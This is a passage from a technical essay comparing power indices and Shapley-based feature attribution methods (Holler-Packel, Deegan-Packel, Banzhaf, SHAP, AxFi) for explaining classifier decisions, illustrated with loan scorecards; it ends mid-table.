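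The two AXp-based indices go wrong because they credit features only for minimal sufficient sets. The AXps that contain C but not B are ACD and ACE. Replacing C with B gives ABD and ABE, which are still sufficient, with 70 points each, but are no longer minimal, because A and B reach 51 points without D or E. C therefore gets credit for two AXps, while B gets none for the two stronger sets that replace them. B does get credit for AB, and C has no equivalent because AC is not sufficient. Both B and C belong to BCDE, so C appears in three AXps and B in two.

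Deegan-Packel ranks C above B because it uses only minimal sets, not because of how it divides the credit. The Johnston index, proposed in 1978, also divides one unit equally within each coalition, but it uses every winning coalition that has a critical member and gives credit only to the critical members. On the scorecard it gives A 7, B 2.25 and C about 0.92. C's score equals its raw Deegan-Packel sum because C is critical only in AXps. B's score is three times its Deegan-Packel sum because B also receives half a unit for each of ABC, ABD and ABE. Freixas, Marciniak and Pons (2012), in *On the ordinal equivalence of the Johnston, Banzhaf and Shapley power indices*, prove that these three indices rank players identically in a class of games that includes every weighted game.

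The reversal also requires AXps of different sizes. Freixas and Kurz prove that if all the minimal winning coalitions have the same number of members, and desirability can rank every pair of players, then Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel also rank the players by desirability. Suppose every AXp has three features, and we replace a feature in one AXp with a more desirable feature from outside it. The new set is sufficient and has three features, and any AXp inside it must also have three, so the new set is an AXp. The more desirable feature therefore gets at least as much credit as the less desirable one. This argument fails on the scorecard because AB has only two features.

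AXps of unequal size don't always reverse the order of the features. On a card with 2, 1, 1 and 1 points and a threshold of 3, the AXps have two or three members, and the Holler-Packel counts are 3, 2, 2 and 2. An analyst who finds AXps of several sizes therefore has reason to check the order, but not yet to distrust it.

### Whether the reversal is a defect

Felsenthal and Machover regard any measure of voting power that violates local monotonicity as "pathological" and would disqualify it, as Freixas and Kurz report. Their view is appealing for the scorecard because B can complete every set of conditions that C can, and one that C can't. It is hard to name a kind of influence on the approval that C has and B lacks. Critics in the voting literature have compared such an index to a thermometer that fails to rise in a flame, which shows that the thermometer is broken and reveals nothing new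 about heat.

Holler defends the violation as useful. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices never rank a voter with less weight above one with more, so, Holler argues, they cannot reveal the properties of a decision that such a reversal indicates. *Local Monotonicity of Power* (2004) treats monotonicity as a property that a game may or may not have, rather than an axiom for every index. A designer can then use an index that can violate it to find voting rules under which more votes do mean more power. Holler and Napel (2004) add that requiring monotonicity assumes a close relationship between votes and power, although scholars study power indices mainly because votes are a poor proxy for power. They also note that the normalised Banzhaf index satisfies local monotonicity but fails two related conditions, one about transferring votes and one about forming blocs.

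The point about votes and power is weaker than it looks. Local monotonicity rules out only giving a voter with more votes less power than a voter with fewer. It does not require power to be proportional to weight, and it allows a voter with 47 votes and a voter with 5 to have equal power. The desirability relation is defined without weights, so the objection holds even for someone who has never seen the points on the card.

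Part of the disagreement comes from the distinction between power as influence and power as a share of a payoff. Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* bases a critique of Holler's index on this distinction. If power is a share of a payoff, a reversal can make sense. A and B together need nobody else, while A and C still need a partner, so C can join more small coalitions. But Holler prefers to classify the index as a measure of influence, and the reversal is hardest to justify under that interpretation.

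Kurz (2018), in *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?*, takes a position between the two. Kurz would not reject the Holler-Packel index for this violation, and partly accepts that it may detect special games, but has seen no convincing explanation of what it detects. The theorem about equal sizes gives a partial explanation. A reversal on a scorecard shows that some AXps are shorter than others, and that a short one makes members of a longer set redundant. This is sometimes worth knowing, but anyone who has computed the index already has the list of AXps and can see their sizes without looking for reversals.

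Freixas and Kurz tried to fix the Holler-Packel count by mixing it with the raw Banzhaf count. If swings have weight t and AXps have weight 1 − t, B's score on the scorecard is 2 + 3t and C's is always 3, so their scores are equal when t is one third. Freixas and Kurz found that guaranteeing the right order in weighted games generally requires a mixture closer to Banzhaf than to Holler-Packel.

### Counting contrastive explanations instead

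An analyst could apply the same formulas to the CXps, of which the scorecard has seven: AB, AC, AD, AE, BCD, BCE and BDE. The order of B and C then reverses under both Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel:

| Score | Sets counted | A | B | C, D, E (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, raw count | AXps | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| | CXps | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | AXps | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.917 |
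| | CXps | 2 | 1.5 | 1.167 |
| Shapley-Shubik | either | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.117 |
| Banzhaf | either | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.188 |

Holler-Packel now ties B with A, and Deegan-Packel gives the same order as Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf. The applicant, scorecard and formulas are unchanged, and the only difference is whether the analyst asks what secured the approval or what could have prevented it.

For any decision, Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf give each feature the same score whether the game is about guaranteeing the decision or changing it. Létoffé and colleagues prove this by pairing the swings, which are the cases where a feature is critical. Suppose S is not sufficient for the decision but becomes sufficient when feature i joins it. Let T contain all the features outside S except i. Since S with i is sufficient, changing only features in T cannot alter the decision. Since S alone is not sufficient,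 changing features in T together with i can. Feature i is therefore critical when it joins T in the game about changing the decision. The same steps work in reverse, so each swing in one game has exactly one partner in the other.

Equal numbers of swings give equal Banzhaf scores. For Shapley-Shubik, if S has s members, then T has n − 1 − s. The weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n! is the same when s and n − 1 − s are swapped, so each swing has the same weight as its partner.

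The pairs also explain why the other two indices change:

| Condition | Swing that secures approval | Partner swing that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| B | AB (minimal) | BCDE |
| B | ABC | BDE (minimal) |
| B | ABD | BCE (minimal) |
| B | ABE | BCD (minimal) |
| B | BCDE (minimal) | AB (minimal) |
| C | ACD (minimal) | BCE (minimal) |
| C | ACE (minimal) | BCD (minimal) |
| C | BCDE (minimal) | AC (minimal) |

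B has five swings in each game, but only two of them occur in AXps and four in CXps. C has three swings in each game, all in minimal sets. An index that counts only minimal sets therefore omits three of B's swings when it counts AXps and one when it counts CXps, but none of C's.

Counting CXps does not always remove reversals. Létoffé and colleagues use a rule that requires feature 1 together with either feature 2 or both of features 3 and 4. As a scorecard, this could be 3, 2, 1 and 1 points with a threshold of 5. The AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and the CXps are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. The failure of feature 1 alone is enough to lose the approval. Yet feature 1 belongs to only one CXp and feature 2 belongs to two, so the Holler-Packel count on CXps ranks feature 2 first. The count on AXps gives feature 1 a score of 2 and each of the others 1. In this example, the CXp count violates local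 monotonicity and the AXp count satisfies it.

The responsibility index changes too. With AXps, it gives features 1 and 2 a score of 1/2 and features 3 and 4 a score of 1/3. With CXps, feature 1 scores 1 and the other three score 1/2. Feature 2 thus drops from a tie for first to a tie for last. A report that uses any of these three indices needs to specify whether it counted AXps or CXps.

### When Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf must agree

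The Shapley and Banzhaf indices give B and C different scores but rank them in the same order, and the two indices agree on the order of features in every scorecard. The proof again compares swings. Suppose B is at least as desirable as C, and C is critical when it joins some set. If B is not in that set, B would also be critical on joining it. If B is in the set, replacing B with C gives a new set, and B is critical when it joins that one. The result is sufficient because it is the same set as when C joined the original. The new set is insufficient before B joins, because otherwise, by desirability, the original set would have been sufficient without C.

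Each swing of C can therefore be matched to a different swing of B with the same number of other features present. On the scorecard, B has one more swing than C with one other condition present, one more with two, and the same number at every other size. Any index that weights swings only by size, with a positive weight for each size, therefore ranks B above C.

A simple game is *complete* if any two of its players can be ranked by desirability. Tomiyama proved in 1987 that the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices rank players in the same order in every weighted game, and Diffo Lambo and Moulen extended this to all complete games in 2002 (recounted in Freixas 2009, *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*). The result covers every linear classifier and every scorecard, because the features' margins serve as weights in the sufficiency game. For these models,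 the choice between the two indices can change the gap between two features' scores but not their order.

Freixas extended the result to cooperative games whose values are not limited to 0 and 1, and found exactly when all indices that give each coalition size a positive weight rank the players identically. The condition compares players' marginal contributions, summed separately for each coalition size. For every pair of players, one player's sums must be at least as large as the other's at every size. If a pair fails this test, some two of these indices disagree about how to rank it.

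When the test fails, Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf can still agree on the order of the features, but another reasonable weighting may not give the same order. In one of Freixas's examples, a coalition needs at least four of features 4 to 8, plus either feature 1 or both of features 2 and 3. Shapley-Shubik gives feature 1 a score of 25/210 and each of features 4 to 8 a score of 33/210. Banzhaf gives them 9/64 and 10/64, so both indices rank feature 1 below features 4 to 8. If every other feature is present with probability one quarter instead of one half, the order reverses, because feature 1 is then critical with probability 0.0146 and feature 4 with probability 0.0139.

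Freixas (2011), in *Ordinal equivalence of power indices*, observes that almost all real voting systems with yes/no decisions are complete, meaning that any two voters can be compared by desirability. The United States federal system is an exception, because a senator and a member of the House cannot be compared this way. Freixas considers the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices almost indistinguishable for ranking voters, but that conclusion depends on how people design voting systems. A classifier that can reach the same decision by alternative routes can easily be incomplete, like the federal system.

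### Rules with two different routes

Suppose a lender approves any applicant who meets both A and B, or at least three of five other conditions, and this applicant meets all seven. A and any one of the five are incomparable under the desirability relation. If only B is present, adding A secures approval but adding one of the five does not. If only two of the five are present, adding a third secures approval but adding A does not.

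A second lender has twelve conditions in two groups, and approves anyone who meets all three conditions in the first group or at least six of the nine in the second. Again, the applicant meets them all. The scores are:

| Score | First lender: A or B | First lender: each of the five | Second lender: each of the three | Second lender: each of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.1429 | 0.1429 | 0.0848 | 0.0828 |
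| Banzhaf | 0.2500 | 0.2813 | 0.1865 | 0.1914 |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | 0.5 | 2 | 0.333 | 9.333 |
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 1 | 6 | 1 | 56 |
| Responsibility index | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

For the first lender, Shapley-Shubik gives each of the seven conditions 1/7. A is critical when B is present along with at most two of the other five conditions. That happens in one set of size one, five sets of size two and ten sets of size three. The Shapley weights for these sizes are 1/42, 1/105 and 1/140, so A's score is 1/42 + 5/105 + 10/140 = 1/7. B has the same score by symmetry, and the other five conditions share the remaining 5/7 equally.

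A has 16 swings, so its Banzhaf score is 16/64. Each of the five is critical when exactly two of the other four are present and A and B are not both present. There are six ways to choose the two and three allowed combinations of A and B, so each of the five scores 18/64, or 9/32. A has fewer swings, but one of them occurs with only one other condition present. Shapley-Shubik gives that swing more weight than any of the others, which exactly offsets the smaller number of swings, so A and each of the five get the same Shapley-Shubik score.

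For the second lender, Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf rank the two groups of conditions in opposite orders. A condition from the group of three has 382 swings out of a possible 2,048, and one from the group of nine has 392, so Banzhaf ranks the latter higher. But 46 of the 382 swings occur with four or fewer other conditions present, and none of the 392 do. Those 46 swings account for 12% of the Banzhaf score of a condition in the smaller group and 18% of its Shapley-Shubik score. Their extra weight under Shapley-Shubik more than offsets the smaller number of swings, so that index ranks the condition from the group of three higher. The gaps are only about 2.4% under Shapley-Shubik and 2.6% under Banzhaf, so it would be unwise to tell an applicant, based on these two indices, that either group was clearly more important.

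The other three scores differ by much more, and in opposite directions. Each of the nine conditions belongs to 56 AXps, because there are 56 ways to choose the other five members from the remaining eight conditions, while each of the three belongs to only one. A condition in the larger group therefore scores 56 times as high as one in the smaller group under Holler-Packel, and 28 times as high under Deegan-Packel. The responsibility index depends only on the size of the shortest AXp containing a condition, which is six for the larger group and three for the smaller, so conditions in the smaller group score twice as high.

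The 56 AXps are all instances of one clause, "at least six of nine". Counting CXps instead of AXps removes most of the imbalance. Preventing approval at the second lender requires one of the three conditions and four of the nine to fail, so every CXp has five members. Each condition in the smaller group belongs to 126 CXps, and each condition in the larger group belongs to 168. Conditions in the larger group still rank first, but by 4 to 3 instead of 56 to 1.

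The indices can disagree only if a model has more than two routes. If a lender accepts either a steady job with two years' tenure or a guarantor with collateral, the job and the guarantor are incomparable under the desirability relation. But every index gives the four features equal scores, because the two routes have the same form.

### How far apart two features are

Even when no index reverses a pair of features, the gap between them can vary a great deal. For the loan rule of Biradar and colleagues, the AXps are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. The credit score outweighs age by these ratios:

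| Score | Credit score | Age | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | 1 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 to 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5 to 1 |

Age is critical in only one case, when purpose is present and credit score and bank balance are both absent. Credit score is critical when bank balance is absent and age and purpose are not both present, which covers three sets, including the empty one. Shapley-Shubik gives the empty set a weight of 1/4, while Banzhaf gives it 1/8, so the gap between credit score and age is wider under Shapley-Shubik.

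Shapley-Shubik does not always exaggerate differences. For example, a lender might require condition A and at least one of nine others. If an applicant meets all ten, each AXp consists of A and one other condition.

| Score | A | Each of the nine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| Holler-Packel, divided by total memberships | 0.5 | 0.056 | 9 to 1 |
| Deegan-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 0.5 | 0.056 | 9 to 1 |
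| Shapley-Shubik | 0.9 | 0.011 | 81 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.998 | 0.002 | 511 to 1 |

A is critical for every set of the other nine conditions except the empty one. The empty set has a tenth of the Shapley-Shubik weight but only 1/512 of the Banzhaf weight, so the gap between A and the other conditions is now wider under Banzhaf. The responsibility index gives A, the one indispensable condition, the same score as each of the nine interchangeable ones.

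A's score of 0.5 under the two AXp-based indices is the highest they could have given it. Kurz cites a theorem that, in games with enough players, these indices give the strongest player either the whole total or at most slightly more than half. When Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel scores are scaled to sum to 1, a feature with less than the whole total never gets more than half. If the feature is not sufficient alone, it shares each of its AXps with at least one other feature. If it is sufficient alone, no other AXp contains it, so any other AXp gives at least as much credit to other features. Shapley-Shubik and normalised Banzhaf scores can come arbitrarily close to any number between one half and 1. A Deegan-Packel or Holler-Packel share of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether a decision depends almost entirely on one feature.

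### Two proposed counterexamples

Létoffé and colleagues argue that some of these orders are plainly wrong. In their example against Holler-Packel, the AXps are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Features 2 to 5 each have a count of 2 and feature 1 has a count of 1, although feature 1 is sufficient for the decision by itself and feature 2 needs four other features.

The intuition is compelling here because desirability supports it. Adding feature 1 to any set makes it sufficient, so feature 1 can replace feature 2 in any sufficient set, but feature 2 cannot always replace feature 1. The other indices all put feature 1 first. The scores for features 1 and 2 are 61/64 and 3/64 under Banzhaf, 17/21 and 3/70 under Shapley-Shubik, and 1 and 2/5 under Deegan-Packel. The Holler-Packel count also puts feature 1 first if it is taken over CXps, because feature 1 belongs to all five of them and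 feature 2 to only one. The count over AXps correctly gives the number of explanations that contain each feature, but that number is a poor guide to importance in this case.

Their example against the responsibility index is less clear-cut. One AXp is {1, 8}, and ten others consist of feature 2 and any two of features 3 to 7. (The published list repeats {2, 5, 6} where the pattern calls for {2, 6, 7}.) The responsibility index gives feature 1 a score of 1/2 and feature 2 a score of 1/3. Létoffé and colleagues think feature 2 should come first because it appears in ten AXps that are only slightly longer. The remaining indices agree with them about feature 2, but not about what comes next:

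| Score | Features 1 and 8 (each) | Feature 2 | Features 3 to 7 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.190 | 0.357 | 0.052 |
| Banzhaf | 0.297 | 0.609 | 0.094 |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | 0.5 | 3.333 | 1.333 |
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Responsibility index | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf put feature 1 well above feature 3, while Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel put it well below.

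Desirability does not rank features 1 and 2 against each other. If feature 8 is present, adding feature 1 secures the decision and adding feature 2 does not. If features 3 and 4 are present, the reverse is true. Someone looking for the shortest guarantee of the decision has a reason to prefer feature 1, and the responsibility index is correct for that purpose. Someone who wants to know how often a feature makes the difference has a reason to prefer feature 2.

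The intuition also depends on feature 2 belonging to as many as ten AXps. Suppose it needed any two of three features instead of any two of five. It would then belong to three AXps, and Holler-Packel would still favour it over feature 1 by 3 to 1 and Deegan-Packel by 2 to 1. But Banzhaf would give both features 3/8, and Shapley-Shubik would give both 7/30.

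## The same index on different value functions

The Shapley formula works on any value function. The previous sections mostly applied it to the sufficiency game. SHAP, by far its most common use in machine learning, applies it to a model's average output. Changing the game while keeping the formula shows how much of a feature's score comes from the formula and how much from the game.

### Three values for the same set of features

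Take a classifier κ, an input a, and a set S of features that an analyst holds at their actual values. At least three quantities could serve as the value of S:

- *expected output*, the average of κ(x) over all inputs x that agree with a on S;
- *probability of keeping the class*, the proportion of those inputs for which κ(x) = κ(a);
- *sufficiency*, which is 1 if that proportion is 1 and 0 otherwise.

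A feature's *SHAP score* is its Shapley value in the expected-output game. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) defines a sufficient set as one that keeps the class with probability 1. The sufficiency game therefore assigns 0 to any set that keeps the class with a smaller probability.

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. The input is (1, 0), and all four possible inputs are equally likely.

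| | Expected output | Probability of keeping the class | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature fixed | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Feature 1 fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of feature 1** | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of feature 2** | −1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

The only AXp is {1}, so feature 2 is irrelevant and scores zero in the sufficiency game. In the expected-output game, fixing feature 2 first lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2, and fixing it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/8, the mean of −1/4 and 0. The Banzhaf index gives the same values, as it always does with two features.

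Expected output and the probability of keeping the class agree here because the class is 1. When a 0/1 classifier returns 0, the two games give scores of the same size but opposite signs. They differ more when a model has three or more classes. Suppose a model codes low, medium and high risk as 0, 1 and 2. It rates anyone with feature 1 as medium risk, and everyone else as high risk if they have feature 2 and low risk if they don't. For a borrower who has both features, the SHAP scores are −1/4 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2, although feature 1 alone determines the class. The probability game gives 1/2 and 0, and the sufficiency game gives 1 and 0.

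If the developer had coded medium as 0, low as 1 and high as 2, the SHAP scores would be −7/8 and 1/8, while the other two games would not change. Numeric codes make sense for ordered bands, where an average is meaningful, but not for classes such as three types of loan.

The sufficiency game also works for models that predict a number. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva treat two outputs as the same when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ. A set of features is then sufficient if fixing those features keeps the prediction within δ of the original prediction.

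### SHAP scores on the scorecard

SHAP scores depend on the distribution of inputs. If half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others, all 32 combinations are equally likely, and the lender approves 13 of them. The expected output is then 13/32 when no conditions are fixed and 1 when all are fixed at the approved applicant's values. By efficiency, the applicant's SHAP scores add up to the difference, 19/32.

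| Condition | Shapley-Shubik | SHAP, half of applicants meet each condition | SHAP, 90% meet each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.272 | 0.0180 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.0050 |
| C, D, E (each) | 0.117 | 0.074 | 0.0046 |
| Total | 1 | 0.594 | 0.037 |

The SHAP and Shapley-Shubik columns are closely related. Fixing A at "met" raises the chance of approval by half the probability that A is critical, because A had an even chance of being met anyway. For the other conditions, SHAP uses the two-step draw from the section on Shapley-Shubik, in which p is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 and each condition is then fixed at "met" with probability p. A condition left free is still met half the time, so each of the others is met with probability (1 + p)/2, which ranges from one half to 1.

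A's SHAP score is therefore the area under its "chance of being critical" curve from one half to 1, while its Shapley-Shubik score is the area under the whole curve. The upper half contributes 0.272 of A's Shapley-Shubik score of 0.450. Summed over all five conditions, the upper halves total 19/32 and the lower halves total 13/32, which is the approval rate.

If 90% of applicants meet each condition, only the area from 0.9 to 1 counts. The lender then approves 96% of applicants, which leaves 0.037 to divide, and B is barely ahead of C. Shapley-Shubik scores stay the same because the sufficiency game depends on which inputs are possible, not on how common they are. Someone who wants to know why this applicant did better than average has a reason to prefer the SHAP column, because the applicant's lead over the average is small when nearly everyone qualifies. But someone asking what secured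 the approval would not expect the answer to depend on other applicants.

The difference is starker for the refused applicant who meets only A and C. The single AXp is BDE. With half of applicants meeting each condition, the scores are:

| Condition | Status | SHAP | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | +0.223 | 0 |
| B | unmet | −0.277 | 1/3 |
| C | met | +0.088 | 0 |
| D, E (each) | unmet | −0.220 | 1/3 |

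The SHAP scores add up to −13/32, the drop from the average approval rate to zero. Ranking the conditions by the size of their SHAP scores puts A ahead of D and E, although A does not help guarantee the refusal.

### The critique of SHAP's value function

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticize rankings of this kind in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They test whether SHAP scores agree with feature relevance by looking for four faults: an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute score than a relevant one, a relevant feature with a score of zero, and the first and third faults together in one decision. The refusal above has the first two. They find the same faults in exactly computed scores, so their objection does not depend on the approximations in the SHAP software.

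One of their examples is a classifier that returns x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. A lender might use such a rule to check payslips (x₂) for employees and tax returns (x₃) for the self-employed. An employee whose payslips and tax returns are both in order gets a loan. For this applicant, the AXps are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant. Features 1, 2 and 3 have SHAP scores of 0, 3/8 and 1/8, compared with Shapley-Shubik scores of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

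Employment scores zero because two effects cancel. If the analyst has fixed only the good payslips, fixing employment raises the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1, because the lender will check the payslips. If the analyst has fixed only the good tax returns, fixing employment lowers the chance from 3/4 to 1/2, because the lender will ignore the tax returns. Employment changes nothing in the other two cases.

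If the same employee has bad payslips, the lender refuses. Then the only AXp is {1, 2}, but the unread tax returns have a SHAP score of 1/8.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) cited such cases to challenge any use of Shapley values for ranking features. A revised version appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. In the *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva had suggested replacing Shapley values with a count of the AXps that contain each feature, with shorter AXps weighted more heavily. They doubted that a different value function would fix the problems with Shapley values, at least for a large family of models on which SHAP scores are easy to compute.

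They both then changed their diagnosis. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, written with Olivier Létoffé, they argued that the fault lies solely in the value function and proposed new value functions for the Shapley formula. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to criticality. A power index measures how often a voter is critical to a winning coalition, whereas SHAP measures departures from an average without testing whether a feature is critical. Marques-Silva (2026) continued this work in a July talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution: From SHAP to nuSHAP*.

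A defender of SHAP can reply that expected output measures something different. For the classifier "x₁ or x₂", learning only that x₂ = 0 lowers the probability that the output is 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. That value is evidence against the outcome that occurred, so its score of −1/8 has the right sign. For the refused applicant, A's score of +0.223 likewise reflects that meeting A counts towards approval, which is true of anyone assessed on this scorecard. Ranking scores by size mixes evidence for the outcome with evidence against it.

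*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) rejects a similar reading, that a non-zero score means the feature would help to change the prediction. An irrelevant feature belongs to no CXp, so changing the prediction never requires changing that feature. The argument is correct, but it does not rebut the claim about evidence, because x₂ = 0 can make an output of 1 less likely even if changing the prediction never requires changing x₂.

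The critics' argument is stronger when they compare the scores with what users have been told. The *Inadequacy* paper and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* both quote early work on the method that promised a score of zero to features with no influence on the prediction. That promise holds for SHAP if "influence" means the ability to affect the average output, but not if it means a role in securing or changing this particular decision, which is the meaning many applicants would assume.

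The axioms do not settle the dispute. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the value of a set. Feature 2 in "x₁ or x₂" is a null player in the sufficiency game but not in SHAP's game, because it changes the expected output. A feature that is not a null player can still score zero if contributions can be negative, which is true of SHAP's game but not of the sufficiency game.

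The evidence reading also fits the zero score for employment less well. Learning only that the applicant is an employee leaves the chance of approval at 1/2. But a user who concluded from the zero that employment made no difference would be wrong, because a self-employed applicant with bad tax returns would be refused, so {1, 3} is a CXp.

Using the probability of keeping the class would not remove these faults. With two classes, it changes at most the signs of the scores, so feature 2 still gets a score of −1/8 in the "or" example and employment still gets zero.

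### Deegan-Packel as a Shapley value

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva suggested a replacement that counts AXps and favours short ones. This description fits the Deegan-Packel index, which is itself the Shapley value of a different game.

Let m(S) be the number of AXps contained in S. On the scorecard, m(AB) is 1, m(ABCD) is 2 because ABCD contains AB and ACD, and m of the full set is 5. This *counting game* is monotone but not simple, because it takes values above 1.

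To find its Shapley value, split the game into one part for each AXp. The part for an AXp M gives 1 to every set that contains M and 0 to every other set. When features arrive in random order, the last member of M to arrive completes it and receives the 1. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/|M| on average. The Shapley value is additive, so a feature's score in the whole game is

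φᵢ(m) = Σ 1/|M|,

summed over the AXps that contain i. This is the raw Deegan-Packel sum.

In the order A, B, C, D, E, for example, B completes AB, D completes ACD, and E completes ACE, ADE and BCDE, so B gets 1 credit, D gets 1 and E gets 3. Shapley-Shubik would give only one credit, to B, because AB already secures approval.

Applying a simpler rule to the same game gives Holler-Packel. The *leave-one-out* score of a feature i is the value of the full set minus the value of the set without i, m(N) − m(N without i). Removing i eliminates exactly the AXps that contain it, so this score is the raw Holler-Packel count, as Haradau and Napel proved.

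Combining three averaging rules with three games gives nine sets of scores. Each cell lists A, B and then C, which has the same score as D and E:

| Rule | Expected output | Sufficiency | Number of AXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Shapley | 0.272, 0.100, 0.074 | 0.450, 0.200, 0.117 | 1.5, 0.75, 0.917 |
| Banzhaf | 0.322, 0.111, 0.088 | 0.688, 0.313, 0.188 | 1.25, 0.625, 0.625 |

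C outranks B only in the last column, and the set ADE shows why. ADE already secures approval, so neither B nor C adds anything to it in the sufficiency game. In the counting game, adding B completes one more AXp and adding C completes two, so features get credit for further guarantees of a decision that is already guaranteed. Banzhaf's weights happen to offset that credit exactly, so B and C tie.

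The counting game also explains the axioms that Biradar and colleagues used to single out the raw Deegan-Packel sum. They required the scores to add up to the number of AXps, which is ordinary efficiency in this game. Their minimal monotonicity is a special case of Young's condition, because if a feature keeps all its AXps and possibly gains more, none of its marginal contributions to the count can fall. They excluded the Shapley value from their framework, but the raw Deegan-Packel sum is the Shapley value of a different game, the counting game.

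### Minimal supports in databases

Database researchers also arrived at the counting game, by asking how to divide responsibility for a true query, such as "is there a route from c to d?", among the stored facts that make it true. A *minimal support* is a set of facts that makes the query true and contains no smaller set that does. It corresponds to an AXp.

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, call the usual method the "drastic" Shapley value. Its value function, like the sufficiency game, assigns 1 to a set of facts that makes the query true and 0 to any other. They object that the scores always sum to 1, so adding one relevant fact changes the scores of all the others. They propose scoring a fact by adding up a weight for each minimal support that contains it, where the weight depends on the support's size. They prove that when the weight is one divided by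 the size, the score is the Shapley value of the counting game. They credit essentially the same theorem to Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny, who proved it in 2010 for contradictions in knowledge bases.

The two methods compare facts differently in one of Bienvenu and colleagues' examples. A fact e₀ has two minimal supports of three facts each, {e₀, e₁, e₂} and {e₀, e₁, e₃}. Another fact, e₅, has one support of three facts and one of four, which share only e₅. The counting game gives e₀ a score of 2/3 and e₅ a score of 7/12, while the drastic Shapley value gives both about 0.188. The supports of e₀ are smaller on average, but both contain e₁, so a random set is less likely to contain at least one of them than if they did not share e₁. These two effects cancel exactly in the drastic Shapley value. Bienvenu and colleagues see no conceptual reason to think either method explains better,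 though they consider theirs simpler, and it takes less computation for many queries.

They also prove that every weighted sum of minimal supports is the Shapley value of some game. If a set of features earns γ(M) for each AXp M that it contains, the Shapley value gives each member of M a share of γ(M)/|M|. Setting γ(M) to w × |M| therefore gives every member a chosen weight w. With w = 1, each AXp is worth its own size, and the Shapley value is the raw Holler-Packel count, which is also a leave-one-out score in a different game.

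A weight that falls very steeply with size gives an index close to the responsibility index. Bienvenu and colleagues use 2⁻ᵏⁿ for a support of size k in a database of n facts, so a fact always scores higher than another if its smallest support is smaller. On the scorecard, the weights are 2⁻¹⁰ for AB, 2⁻¹⁵ for each three-member AXp and 2⁻²⁰ for BCDE. A and B tie under the responsibility index because both belong to AB, but here A's three other AXps put it ahead of B. C, D and E come last.

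These results weaken any argument that a score deserves trust because it is a Shapley value. Any list of scores is the Shapley value of a game in which each coalition is worth the sum of its members' scores. The theorem about the counting game is informative because the game can be interpreted as a measure of robustness. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, an answer counts as more robust in this game when it has more minimal supports. A user who wants to reward that kind of robustness has a reason, independent of Riker's theory of coalitions, to choose Deegan-Packel.

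### AxFi: credit for ruling out changed decisions

The sufficiency game assigns zero to every insufficient set, however close the set comes to securing a decision. On the scorecard, the sets {A, C} and {D} both get zero, even though an applicant who meets A and C has a 7/8 chance of approval and one who meets D has a 1/2 chance when the other conditions are decided by coin tosses.

Huang and colleagues designed their 2025 scores to use this lost information without returning to expected output. Their method, *AxFi* (adversarial examples-based feature importance), starts from *adversarial examples*, which are altered inputs that the model puts in a different class. They consider only alterations that change no more features than necessary, so that the altered features form a CXp. Fixing any member of a CXp rules out all of its adversarial examples. The value of a set S is

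v(S) = (1/n) × Σ wⱼ,

where n is the number of CXps, wⱼ is the number of adversarial examples belonging to CXp j, and the sum runs over the CXps that share at least one feature with S. The AxFi scores are the Shapley and Banzhaf values of this game.

The Shapley version has a formula much like Deegan-Packel's. The first member of a CXp to arrive gets the credit, because fixing one feature is enough to block that change, whereas in the counting game the credit goes to the last member of an AXp to arrive. Each member is equally likely to arrive first, so CXp Y gives each of its members w/(n|Y|). If all the weights are 1, the score is the raw Deegan-Packel sum over CXps divided by the number of CXps.

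Huang and colleagues illustrate the game with the classifier that has two three-valued features and one two-valued feature, at the input (2, 1, 2). Its CXps are:

| CXp | Adversarial examples | Credit to each member |
|---|---|---|
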